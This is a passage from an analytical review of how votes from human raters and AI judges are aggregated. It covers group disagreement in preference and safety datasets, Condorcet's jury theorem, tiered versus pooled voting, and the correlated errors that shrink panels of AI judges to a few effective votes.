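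The rules scored almost the same at predicting shares, with fairness indices of 0.98 or 0.99 on the main distance measure. The adaptive rule reverts to plain averaging when the index is above 0.9, which may explain why those two were so similar. The differences were larger for ranking. When the reward gave credit for putting answers in exactly the right positions, the adaptive rule had the best average score, 0.61, against 0.58 for plain averaging. The paper's text also gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-group score, but the results table lists 0.45, slightly below the 0.47 for plain averaging.

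In *APPA*, Srewa and colleagues raised the threshold for returning to a plain average to 0.99 to keep the adaptive weights active longer. They tested three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on the Pew questions and on OpinionQA, a survey of American demographic groups. On the Pew questions, the adaptive rule gave the worst-served country a better score in every case.

| Worst-served country's score | Lowest-score rule | Plain average | Adaptive rule |
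|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting shares, Gemma | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.843 |
| Predicting shares, Llama | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.834 |
| Predicting shares, Qwen | 0.786 | 0.706 | 0.809 |
| Ranking answers, Gemma | 0.420 | 0.359 | 0.461 |
| Ranking answers, Llama | 0.431 | 0.417 | 0.487 |
| Ranking answers, Qwen | 0.409 | 0.353 | 0.429 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 28% over plain averaging corresponds to Gemma's ranking scores for its worst-served country, which were 0.461 with the adaptive rule and 0.359 with plain averaging. The adaptive rule's gain over the original model was only about 6%. The original model scored 0.434 for that country, and the score fell to 0.329 when the researchers fine-tuned the model before the reward training.

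The adaptive rule's advantage was less consistent among American groups. For ranking, the lowest-score rule served the worst-off group slightly better than the adaptive rule on two of the three models. For predicting shares, the lowest-score rule also had the higher average score with Qwen, the smallest model (0.823 against 0.780). Srewa and colleagues suggest that a model this small may respond too weakly to the reward for the adaptive weights to help.

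Before the reward training, the models were fine-tuned on the most common answer to each question. On the Pew ranking task, this lowered Gemma's average score from 0.461 to 0.339. The paper attributes the drop to majority labels misrepresenting minority groups, but the same training raised Llama's score from 0.363 to 0.461 and Qwen's from 0.326 to 0.360, so majority labels alone cannot explain it.

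Neither the 2025 evaluation nor *APPA* reports how often the combined choice differs from the pooled majority's. All their measures compare the model with each group's own opinions and weight every country equally, whatever its population. A model could therefore do well on all of them even if most people in the pooled survey had rejected its top answer. Researchers could check this by comparing the model's top answer to each question with the most popular answer among all respondents. They would also have to decide whether to weight respondents by national population, since that could change the majority's answer.

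## How often do rater groups disagree in real feedback data?

A reversal can happen only when panels lean in opposite directions. Researchers have measured such disagreement between experts and crowd workers, between people writing in different languages, and between demographic groups. Their figures mostly show how often a reversal is possible, because researchers have rarely counted the same ballots with and without tiers to see whether the result changes.

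### Experts and crowd workers

The most direct comparison of rater groups uses MultiPref, a set of 10,461 pairs of responses from six AI models. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on reward models, the experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field. *Whose Gold?*, by Anik Jha, shows that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs, although MultiPref's creators had assumed that raters within a group would not vary.

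With two raters in each group, any disagreement within a group leaves it without a majority. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these, counting "tie" as a verdict, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha repeated the analysis on MT-Bench, an older set of human judgments in which the benchmark's authors and recruited experts had rated some of the same items. On the 246 items where both groups were unanimous, they gave different verdicts on 30.5% and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

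Jha calls these opposite choices winner reversals, but on MultiPref they do not overturn any majority. When both experts choose A and both crowd workers choose B, the vote is tied 2–2 by ballot and 1–1 by group.

It is also unclear how much of the 9.2% comes from expertise. When four people split 2–2, there are three ways to divide them into two pairs, and one of these puts the A-voters together and the B-voters together. Pairing them at random would therefore turn a third of 2–2 splits into a clash between two unanimous "groups". Jha does not report how often randomly formed pairs clash, which one would need to know to separate group differences from ordinary disagreement between individuals.

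Analyzing all 10,461 comparisons also requires a rule for what verdict to assign to a pair of raters who disagree, and the choice of rule greatly changes the result.

| Verdict when a pair splits | Opposite winners |
|---|---|
| Always a tie | 2.5% |
| B if either rater chose it, otherwise a tie | 9.4% |
| A if either rater chose it, otherwise a tie | 16.8% |
| A if either rater chose it, otherwise B | 29.8% |

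The 2.5% in the first row and the 9.2% above count the same cases, about 265 comparisons in which two unanimous pairs oppose each other, but use different denominators. The higher figures include clashes that the tie-breaking rule creates. Suppose both crowd workers choose B, while one expert chooses A and the other B. A rule that breaks ties in favour of A records the experts as choosing A, so the groups appear to clash even though three of the four people chose B. Raters in MultiPref favoured B over A by 1.78 to 1, so a split pair often faces a pair that chose B, and rules that favour A produce more of these clashes. Jha describes 9.2% as a floor because unanimous comparisons are probably easier. It is a floor only if split pairs have a true verdict, and with two people there may be none.

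The disagreements largely cancel out when Jha ranks the models. Expert and crowd labels put the six models in the same order on both datasets. On MultiPref, switching from one group to the other moved a model's win rate by at most 2.8 percentage points. The order only narrowly held, since the closest two models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places.

Adjacent models in a larger ranking tend to have closer win rates, so a change of raters is more likely to reorder them. If models were evenly spaced over the same range of win rates, Jha estimates that changing the group of raters would displace at least one model with probability 0.28 in a ranking of six, 0.86 in a ranking of ten and 0.9997 in a ranking of twenty. In support, Jha cites a random resampling of the real comparisons, which also gives 0.28 for six models. This match is weak support, because the real models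 are not evenly spaced, and a ranking in which one pair has a 38% chance of swapping must have at least a 38% chance of changing. The figures for ten and twenty models are best read as rough estimates of a real trend.

A developer who trains a reward model or tests an AI judge uses the individual labels, where disagreements have not cancelled out. Jha tested three open-weight judges, and all three agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. A judge's reported rate of agreement with humans therefore depends partly on which humans the developer hired. Swapping the order of the responses had a larger effect, making the judges change their choice in 24% to 45% of comparisons.

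### Languages, ages and politics

LMArena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups 37,109 of these votes by prompt language. About 71% of the votes were on English prompts and the rest on Polish, Russian or Chinese ones. For each pair of models, the paper calculates the chance that two randomly drawn language groups, weighted by their number of votes, have opposite majorities. For the five most divided pairs, this chance was 42% to 47%.

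Those published figures can never exceed 50%, so they are less dramatic than they seem. Each equals 2s(1 − s), where s is the share of votes on a pair that comes from languages preferring the first model. The most divided pair was Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4. The English group preferred Opus and cast 54 of the 86 votes, while the other three groups preferred Gemini and cast 32, which gives 2 × 54/86 × 32/86, or 46.7%. The measure depends on how the votes are divided among languages and doesn't reflect how strongly each group prefers its model.

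The majorities are also fragile, because every non-English majority in the five most divided pairs rests on between 5 and 30 votes. If two models were evenly matched and language made no difference, chance alone would set English against the other three languages about one time in eight. The 23 models in this analysis form 253 pairs, so a handful of such splits is weak evidence that language groups really differ on those pairs.

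In four of the five pairs, the three smaller language groups all opposed the English-language group. Counting one vote per language would give a 3–1 result against people writing in English, who cast 63% to 70% of the individual votes on those pairs. This could easily reverse the overall majority, but whether it did depends on the size of each group's majority, which Khalaf and colleagues do not list.

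A larger sample gives stronger evidence of language differences. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 votes from the same site, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted a separate ranking to each group with at least 50 votes and found that models were much further apart in the rankings for single languages than in the overall one. Fifty votes are far too few to rank 52 models, and small samples exaggerate gaps, but rankings fitted to random groups of votes showed less spread, so sample size probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, came last among users writing in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

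People writing in different languages also judge different responses. If Polish and English users prefer different models, their tastes may differ, or one model may write better Polish. In the second case, the groups could agree about every response they both read.

HUMAINE avoids some of this problem by recruiting only in the United States and Britain. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, asked 23,404 people to chat with two unnamed models at once and choose between them. Out of 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

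Khalaf and colleagues applied their measure to HUMAINE's ethnic and political groups and found substantial disagreement too. They show it pair by pair in heatmaps but give no overall rate. They did not group people by age, which had the largest effect in Petrova and colleagues' analysis.

### What a single winner leaves out

All of these studies ask people to choose between responses, which can make raters look more divided than they are, because two people who choose differently may both find either response acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* tested this with 20 participants in Malaysia, who read three responses to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses each had the support of two or more raters, so a procedure that keeps only one winner would discard a response that most raters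 accepted.

The choice of winner also distorted the totals.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts won | 57 | 36 | 14 |
| Prompts with majority support | 79 | 80 | 73 |
| Total acceptances | 212 | 220 | 193 |

Response A won far more prompts than B, although raters accepted B more often. Ties probably explain much of this. With only three raters, two responses often receive the same number of acceptances, and the analysis broke these ties arbitrarily.

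*Hidden Consensus* interprets the discarded responses as signs of different cultural and practical outlooks, and the raters' written reasons support that for some prompts. The 79% figure does not support it, because careless or random rating would produce nearly the same number. Raters accepted 65% of all responses. If each acceptance were independent, with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have two or more responses with majority support. The figure is better evidence of what choosing a single winner discards than of why people disagree. The study also assigned raters to prompts without regard to ethnicity or region, so it cannot show whether one group's choices displaced another's.

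### Safety ratings

Safety datasets are more useful for studying reversals, because each item often has many raters. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) sorted raters into four cultural groups using their countries' World Values Survey results. The groups differ in how traditional or secular their countries are, and in whether people there value security or self-expression more. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one group would probably call it unsafe.

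| Dataset | What people rated | Culturally sensitive items |
|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 13.9% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 13.1% |
| CREHate | Possibly hateful text | 11.1% |
| D3 | Possibly offensive text | 10.9% |

"Probably" here means a probability above 50%. Raising that threshold to 70% cuts the overall rate to about 3%, so most of these cases are uncertain. That is expected, since a group may have as few as three raters on an item.

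If three or four groups rate such an item and each group gets one vote, the one group that finds it unsafe is outvoted. It can still win the pooled vote of all raters if it is large or united enough. One of Saakyan and colleagues' examples is a social media post praising Uganda for fighting "violent homosexuality". In one group, 11 of 15 raters called it harmful, and in another, 1 of 5 did. Together, the 20 raters voted 12 to 8 for "harmful", but the two groups tie, and a rule that treats ties as safe would overturn the majority. Saakyan and colleagues do not report how often the pooled vote and the group vote give different verdicts.

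In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring reversals by comparing groups with the overall majority. They fitted simple rules to the DICES ratings, such as treating a conversation as unsafe if it mentions certain topics. Most demographic groups had rules that flagged some conversations the overall majority had called safe. The rules captured less disagreement from women, white raters, graduates and members of Gen Z, who were the largest groups in their categories and so had the most influence on the overall majority. The study still compares only one group at a time with that majority, while a reversal requires most of the groups to oppose it together.

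Other analyses suggest that a person's group only weakly predicts how they will rate an item. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% once the analysis allowed traits to interact, while features of the prompts explained 27%. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found only a weak demographic signal in the DICES safety ratings.

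These findings are compatible with groups taking opposite sides on a tenth of items. A difference of a few percentage points between two groups can put their majorities on opposite sides when about 50% of people consider a prompt harmful, but not when 90% do. Average effects across a dataset can therefore be small even if the groups conflict on the closest questions, where reversals are also most likely.

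### Which datasets could reveal a reversal?

To compare a tiered vote with a pooled vote, researchers need several people to rate the same item and a record of who gave each rating. Early work focused on the second requirement. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) tested whether majority labels agreed with some social groups more than others, and found no significant difference between men and women or between liberals, moderates and conservatives. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let developers choose the make-up of a simulated jury and used a model to predict each juror's vote. Both studies depended on records of individual raters, which many datasets still lack. Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 papers for safety datasets that recorded both demographics and country, and found eight.

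| Dataset | Raters per item | Can it show a reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 123, the same people throughout | Yes |
| PluriHarms | 100, the same people throughout | Yes, after converting scores into verdicts |
| DIVE | About 32 | Yes, with broad groups |
| Community Alignment | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Yes, with a few groups |
| MultiPref | 4, in two groups of two | No, unless a tie-breaking rule creates one |
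| PRISM and HUMAINE | 1 | No |
| LMArena | 1, with no record of who voted | Not on a single response pair |
| HelpSteer2 | Combined scores only | No |

PRISM and HUMAINE record a great deal about each person, but everyone rates their own conversation, so no two people vote on the same one. The publishers of HelpSteer2, a set of scored responses, combined the scores and left out who gave them. LMArena users also write their own prompts, so they vote on different responses. For each pair of models, researchers could still compare the vote count in each language with the pooled count, if they accept that limitation.

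Even a suitable dataset can have too few raters per group for some groupings. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports that DIVE's raters come from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and that each image has ratings from 20 to 30 of these combinations. With about 32 ratings per image, most combinations contribute one or two people. The result of a one-person panel is just that person's vote, so counting by combination would give nearly the same result as pooling all the ratings. Grouping by age or ethnicity alone would make the panels large enough to test.

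*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, the best candidate among datasets of general preferences. Raters from five countries picked the best of four responses, and the dataset records each person's choices. A much smaller minority can win a tiered vote with four options than with two, so reversals might be more common in this dataset than in safety ratings.

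DICES-350 is probably the easiest dataset to start with. *DICES Dataset* (2023) reports that the same 123 Americans rated all 350 conversations, but flags 19 of these raters as unreliable. An analyst could remove those 19 and, before looking at the results, choose how to group the rest into at least three panels and how to treat ties. For each conversation, the analyst would then record the pooled majority, each panel's majority and the majority of the panels. A third count, weighting each panel's verdict by its size, would help show whether a reversal came from ignoring the size of each panel's majority or from giving small panels equal weight.

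Random panels also produce some reversals, so the raw count would mean little by itself. The analyst should therefore shuffle the group labels among the raters thousands of times, keeping each person's ratings together, and count the reversals after each shuffle. If the real groups produced clearly more reversals than the shuffled ones, differences of opinion between the groups would be the likely cause of the excess. If the counts were about the same, splitting the raters into panels would be enough to explain the reversals, regardless of which groups the panels represented.

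With 350 conversations, the estimate would be fairly rough. If the true reversal rate were 5%, there would be about 18 reversals, and the estimated rate would have a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, or more after allowing for the limited number of raters. DICES-350 also includes labels from safety experts, so the analyst could check which of the two verdicts the experts agreed with in each of those cases.

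## When is a tiered verdict less accurate than a pooled one?

When a question has a right answer, such as whether a piece of code contains a security flaw, reversing the majority either introduces an error or corrects one. If evaluators judge independently, are equally accurate and are right more than half the time, reversals introduce more errors than they correct, so the tiered vote is less accurate than the pooled one. When those conditions fail, the tiered vote can be more accurate.

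### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet, who discovered the cycles of majority preference, also published the basic result on voting about facts, in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives its two assumptions:

- **Competence:** every evaluator has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.
- **Independence:** whether one evaluator is right has no bearing on whether another is.

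Under these assumptions, a majority of a larger odd-sized group is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. If each evaluator is right 60% of the time, a majority of nine is right 73.3% of the time and a majority of 81 is right 96.6% of the time. If each is right less than half the time, the probability falls towards zero as the group grows, and a single evaluator does better than any larger group.

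Böttcher and Kernell (2021) point out in *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* that Condorcet also simplified by assuming that everyone votes and that all the votes are tallied in a single count.

Evaluators who never communicate may still not be independent, because relying on the same evidence can lead them to the same mistake. A misleading comment in a program, for example, could convince many reviewers that the code is safe. Considering only cases with the same comment can restore independence, but most reviewers may be wrong in those cases, which violates the competence assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between the independence and competence assumptions.

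### Nine evaluators with a right answer

Suppose nine evaluators meet both assumptions, are each right 60% of the time, and sit in three panels of three. All three members of a panel are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%, so the panel's verdict is right 64.8% of the time. The same calculation for three panels that are each right 64.8% of the time gives 71.6% for the final verdict.

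| Accuracy of each evaluator | Pooled vote | Three panels of three |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73.3% | 71.6% |
| 70% | 90.1% | 88.0% |
| 90% | 99.91% | 99.77% |

The gap comes entirely from 5–4 votes, the only ones that these panels can reverse. At 60% accuracy, the right answer leads 5–4 on 25.1% of questions and the wrong answer leads 5–4 on 16.7%. Random panels reverse 21% of these votes, whichever answer leads, so they overturn a correct majority on 5.4% of questions and correct a wrong one on 3.6%. This makes the tiered vote 1.8 percentage points less accurate.

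A reversal of a 5–4 vote is only weak evidence of a mistake. Four votes on each side cancel out, so if each evaluator is right 60% of the time, the pooled majority is too. The evidence is much stronger when panels overturn a large majority. If neither answer was more likely beforehand, the odds that a majority with a lead of d votes is right are (p/(1 − p))^d, where p is each evaluator's accuracy. When nine of 25 evaluators prevail over the other 16, the lead is seven votes, and at 60% accuracy the odds are about 17 to 1 that the panels have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

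As evaluators improve, the accuracy gap between the tiered and pooled votes eventually shrinks in percentage points, but the ratio of tiered errors to pooled errors grows. For a safety check on millions of responses, that ratio matters more than the gap. When each evaluator is 90% accurate, the tiered vote is wrong about 23 times in 10,000 and the pooled vote about nine times.

### The cost of tiers and the worst panel size

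Böttcher and Kernell prove that when equally able, independent evaluators are right more than half the time, a pooled vote is more accurate than a tiered one, however many tiers there are. In that case the side with more votes is always more likely to be right, so a rule that sometimes picks the other side loses accuracy. If the evaluators are right less than half the time, the tiered vote is more accurate, and at exactly half the two are equally accurate.

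They also give a formula for any number of tiers. If p₀ is the accuracy of one evaluator and every group has k members, with k odd, the accuracy after tier i is

pᵢ = Σ C(k, j) × pᵢ₋₁^j × (1 − pᵢ₋₁)^(k − j), summed from j = (k + 1)/2 to k.

C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k members are right. For groups of three, the formula reduces to pᵢ = 3pᵢ₋₁² − 2pᵢ₋₁³. Starting from 60%, it gives these results.

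| Tiers of three | Evaluators | Tiered vote | Pooled vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| 2 | 9 | 71.6% | 73.3% |
| 3 | 27 | 80.3% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 81 | 89.9% | 96.6% |

Each tier improves on the one below, so a tall hierarchy is far more accurate than one evaluator, but it loses much of the information held by the evaluators at the bottom. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* (Kao and Couzin, 2019) measures this loss with an "effective group size", the number of evaluators whose pooled vote would be as accurate as the hierarchy. The next table applies this measure to 81 evaluators who are each right 60% of the time.

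| Arrangement | Accuracy | Effective group size |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled vote | 96.6% | 81 |
| 27 panels of 3 | 94.4% | about 61 |
| 3 panels of 27 | 94.3% | about 61 |
| 9 panels of 9 | 93.7% | about 57 |
| Four tiers of three | 89.9% | about 39 |

With two tiers, the loss of accuracy is greatest when the number of panels equals the number of evaluators in each, which is also the arrangement that lets the smallest minority win. Böttcher and Kernell prove this for large groups and confirm it numerically for small ones. The result extends to more tiers, so 729 evaluators in three tiers are least accurate when arranged as nine groups of nine panels of nine. Earlier researchers had conjectured that many small panels are generally more accurate than a few large ones. With 81 evaluators, 27 panels of three are slightly more accurate than three panels of 27, but nine panels of nine are less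 accurate than either.

Panel size matters less than the decision to use panels at all, as Kao and Couzin also found. In the table, even the best two-tier arrangement wastes the equivalent of about 20 evaluators, and the worst wastes only about four more.

When panels are large and individual accuracy is just above 50%, a two-tier vote is about as accurate as a pooled vote with 2/π, or 64%, as many evaluators. In a pooled vote of n evaluators, a small rise in individual accuracy raises the accuracy of the verdict by about √(2n/π) times as much. In a tiered vote of g panels of k evaluators, the factors for the two stages multiply to (2/π) × √(gk), which equals the pooled factor when n is 2gk/π. A developer who splits a large pool into large panels on difficult questions therefore loses as much accuracy as by removing about a third of the evaluators.

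### Errors in recording votes

Votes can also be recorded incorrectly. A rater may click the wrong button, or a script may misread an AI judge's answer. Mathematicians call a voting rule's resistance to such errors "noise stability".

In the usual model, every voter chooses between two options by coin toss, and the system then misrecords each vote independently with a small probability ε. The noise stability of a rule is the probability that the verdict stays the same minus the probability that it changes, so a stability of 0.96 means the verdict stays the same 98% of the time. Noise stability measures only how often the recorded verdict matches the intended one, not whether either is correct.

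If many people vote in a single pool and the system misrecords each vote with probability ε, the verdict changes with probability arccos(1 − 2ε)/π, or about (2/π)√ε when errors are rare. This probability does not depend on the number of voters, because more voters produce both more errors and larger leads, and the two effects cancel. If the system misrecords 0.1% of votes, the verdict changes about 2% of the time, the figure given in an article in Salon (2020).

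Simple majority is the most stable voting rule, in the limit of many voters, among those that give both options an equal chance and each voter only a small chance of deciding the outcome. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz proved this "Majority Is Stablest" theorem in *Noise stability of functions with low influences* (2005). Both conditions are necessary. A rule that approves everything never changes its verdict, but it doesn't give both options an equal chance. A dictatorship does, but one voter decides every outcome, and the verdict changes only when the system misrecords that voter's choice, which happens 0.1% of the time in this example. O'Donnell (2014), in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*, notes that dictatorship is the most stable of all rules that give both options an equal chance.

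*Designing Stable Elections* (Heilman, 2021) compares the pooled vote with a simplified Electoral College of 51 equal panels. Random errors are about 5.7 times as likely to change the tiered verdict as the pooled one. This figure, from *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2008), assumes a small error rate ε, with 1/ε above 51 but below the number of voters.

For large panels, the probability of a changed verdict does not depend on size, so each of the 51 panels is as likely to change its verdict as a pooled vote of the whole electorate. A single changed panel alters the final result only if the other 50 are evenly split, which happens 11.2% of the time. The tiered result is therefore 51 × 0.112, or about 5.7, times as likely to change as the pooled one.

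That calculation assumes that two panels almost never change at once, which holds only when errors are extremely rare. At an error rate of 0.1%, on average one of the 51 panels changes its verdict, and the exact probability that the final result changes is 7.7%, or 3.8 times the pooled figure. Heilman also ran simulations with the actual state sizes, and the Electoral College was more than four times as likely as a pooled vote to change its result.

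AI pipelines usually have far fewer panels. By the same reasoning, the ratio for rare errors is 1.5 with three large panels and about 2.5 with nine.

In very small groups, the tiered vote can be more stable than the pooled vote. With nine raters and a 1% error rate, errors change the pooled verdict 2.4% of the time and the tiered verdict, from three panels of three, 2.2% of the time. At this error rate, nine votes rarely contain more than one error. A single error changes the pooled verdict if the other eight votes split 4–4, which has a probability of 27%. It changes the tiered verdict if it changes its own panel's verdict and the other two panels disagree, which has a probability of 25%. At a 10% error rate, several errors often occur together, and the pooled vote is again slightly more stable, with errors changing its verdict 17.6% of the time, compared with 17.9% for the tiered vote.

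Deliberate tampering is a stronger reason to prefer the pooled vote. Heilman proves that if an adversary can change a fixed number of votes after everyone has voted, simple majority lets them reverse the result for the fewest combinations of ballots, among all rules that give both options an equal chance. Tiers let the adversary concentrate on the closest panels. In the 1976 American presidential election, changing 12,791 votes in Ohio and Mississippi would have reversed the result, although the winner led the popular vote by 1.7 million.

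### When the better evaluators vote less

The pooled vote loses its advantage if the most accurate evaluators are also the most likely to abstain. Böttcher and Kernell illustrate this with three groups of five eligible voters. In two groups, members are usually right but only three vote, while in the third, members are usually wrong and all five vote.

Suppose members of the first two groups are right 90% of the time and members of the third only 10% of the time. The pooled vote is right 68.5% of the time, because six voters who are usually right face five who are usually wrong, and one error among the six is often enough to lose. The tiered vote is right 94.5% of the time, because each group gets one vote in the final count, so the first two can outvote the third despite their low turnout, however united the third is.

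Discarding margins makes the tiered vote more accurate here, because the group that loses the largest margin is wrong. Low turnout makes the tiered vote's advantage much larger, but it is not the only cause. Even if all 15 people voted, the tiered vote would be right 98.3% of the time and the pooled vote 95.4%.

The example depends on one group being worse than chance. In the next table, turnout is the same and members of the first two groups are right 70% of the time.

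| Accuracy of the group that all votes | Tiered vote | Pooled vote |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67.0% | 55.4% |
| 50% | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| 60% | 84.6% | 86.0% |

Once the third group is moderately competent, its extra votes add useful information, and the pooled vote is again more accurate. Böttcher and Kernell point out that uneven turnout alone never favours the tiered vote if every group is equally accurate.

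Something similar could happen if busy security experts skipped half their items while a group of careless raters answered everything. A developer could correct for this without tiers by giving more weight to votes from groups with low turnout. In the 90% example, counting each vote from the first two groups as 5/3 of a vote raises the pooled count's accuracy from 68.5% to 92.6%, most of the way to the tiered figure. Some developers may also want equal group votes for fairness, which is separate from accuracy.

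### When evaluators share a misleading cue

Kao and Couzin studied animals that decide in groups, such as schools of fish. These groups often contain subgroups. In their model, each animal bases its vote on one of two cues. Each animal perceives the first cue independently of the other animals, and this cue is right 65% of the time. The second cue is the same for the whole group, like a smell that reaches every animal, and it is right half the time. Each animal follows the first cue with probability 60% and the second with probability 40%.

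When the shared cue is right, each vote is right with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.65, or 79%. When the cue is wrong, the probability falls to 0.6 × 0.65, or 39%, so a majority is more likely to be wrong than a single voter. With nine voters, the model gives these results.

| | Pooled vote | Three panels of three |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cue is right | 97.6% | 96.4% |
| Shared cue is wrong | 24.6% | 26.5% |
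| Average | 61.1% | 61.5% |

Panels make the final verdict less sensitive to the balance of votes. This lowers accuracy somewhat when most voters are right and raises it somewhat when most are wrong. The gain is larger here because misled groups are closer to an even split, where reversals are more common. Tiering helps by making a large group behave like a smaller one, not by helping voters identify the misleading cue.

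In this model, the most accurate pooled vote has only five members and is right 61.7% of the time. A pooled vote of 51 is right about 53% of the time, because the larger group almost always follows the shared cue. Kao and Couzin found that the best way to divide 51 animals into subgroups was to leave six on their own and put the other 45 together, so that the 45 have one vote out of seven. This gives all 51 animals together an effective size of 18.4 and raises their accuracy to about 58%.

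If the subgroups must be about equal in size, the most accurate number of subgroups is often close to the square root of the group's size. In this model, for example, seven panels of seven are right 54.6% of the time, against 52.9% for a pooled vote of the same 49 voters. When voters are independent, the same number of subgroups gives the least accurate results.

This is a weak argument for putting AI evaluators in tiers. Fish have other reasons to stay in a large group, such as protection from predators, but a developer who knew that a shared cue was this harmful could get a better result than seven panels of seven by using only five evaluators and pooling their votes. The developer could also try to remove the cue, for instance by deleting comments from code before reviewers see it.

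The benefit also disappears if evaluators follow the shared cue less often. If they followed it only 20% of the time, each would still be right 52% of the time when the cue was misleading. More votes would then help in every case, and tiering would only reduce accuracy. Whether tiers help AI judges therefore depends on how often the judges are wrong together and whether those who share an error sit on the same panel. Kao and Couzin considered only a cue shared by the whole group, and say the effect of spreading shared information unevenly across subgroups is not yet understood.

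## What do shared errors do to panels of AI judges?

AI judges from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so a panel of them provides much less information than the same number of independent judges would. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama 4.

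The judges did language-inference tasks from three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The bottom row of the table gives the effective number of judges, which is how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel.

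| 1,000 items from each dataset | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine judges | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Prediction for nine independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Shortfall in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |

The predictions come from simulated judges that made the same kinds of errors as the real ones, at the same rates and on items of similar difficulty, but voted independently. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes this independence, and without it the panel loses most of the benefit of having nine members.

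On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same overall error rates would all be right on about 29 items and would almost never all be wrong. Unanimity is much weaker evidence than it looks, because when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

The panel did have some value. On MNLI, its majority was 4.5 points more accurate than its average member, which was right 67.5% of the time. Relying on the best judge instead requires knowing which one it is, and Kohli identified it using the correct answers.

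Some of the 51 shared errors are debatable. Most were on items that also divided people, and on average 35% of the human labels matched the panel's answer. But ambiguity can't be the main explanation, because the effective number rose only to 2.67 on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

### The effective number of judges

The effective number depends on the size of the panel, k, and the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ. The correlation is 0 if one judge's mistakes reveal nothing about another's, and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same items. The formula is

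effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On MNLI the average correlation, φ, was about 0.39, so nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. The first five are already equivalent to 1.96. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 2.5, and the limit for any number of judges is 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The formula comes from survey sampling, where it describes how precisely a sample estimates an average. It does not give the accuracy of a majority vote. The three panels in the table have similar effective numbers, yet their accuracy ranges from 72% to 89%.

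The effective number on MNLI stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the labels or made the models' answers more random. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, the effective number was 1.99. Ten human labels per item had an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, although this comparison favours people because human labels also define the correct answers.

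Weighting the judges' votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. One standard method estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes alone, and another weights judges by their accuracy on items with known answers. The best result from either was on AlphaNLI, where accuracy rose from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing 11% of the shortfall. On MNLI, the first method made the panel less accurate than a plain majority vote. A third method, which used the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the shortfall on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points.

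Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation. That conclusion is too strong, because giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and on SNLI it would have closed 46% of the shortfall. The results do suggest that adjusting the weights helps little if every judge's vote still counts.

### One vote per family

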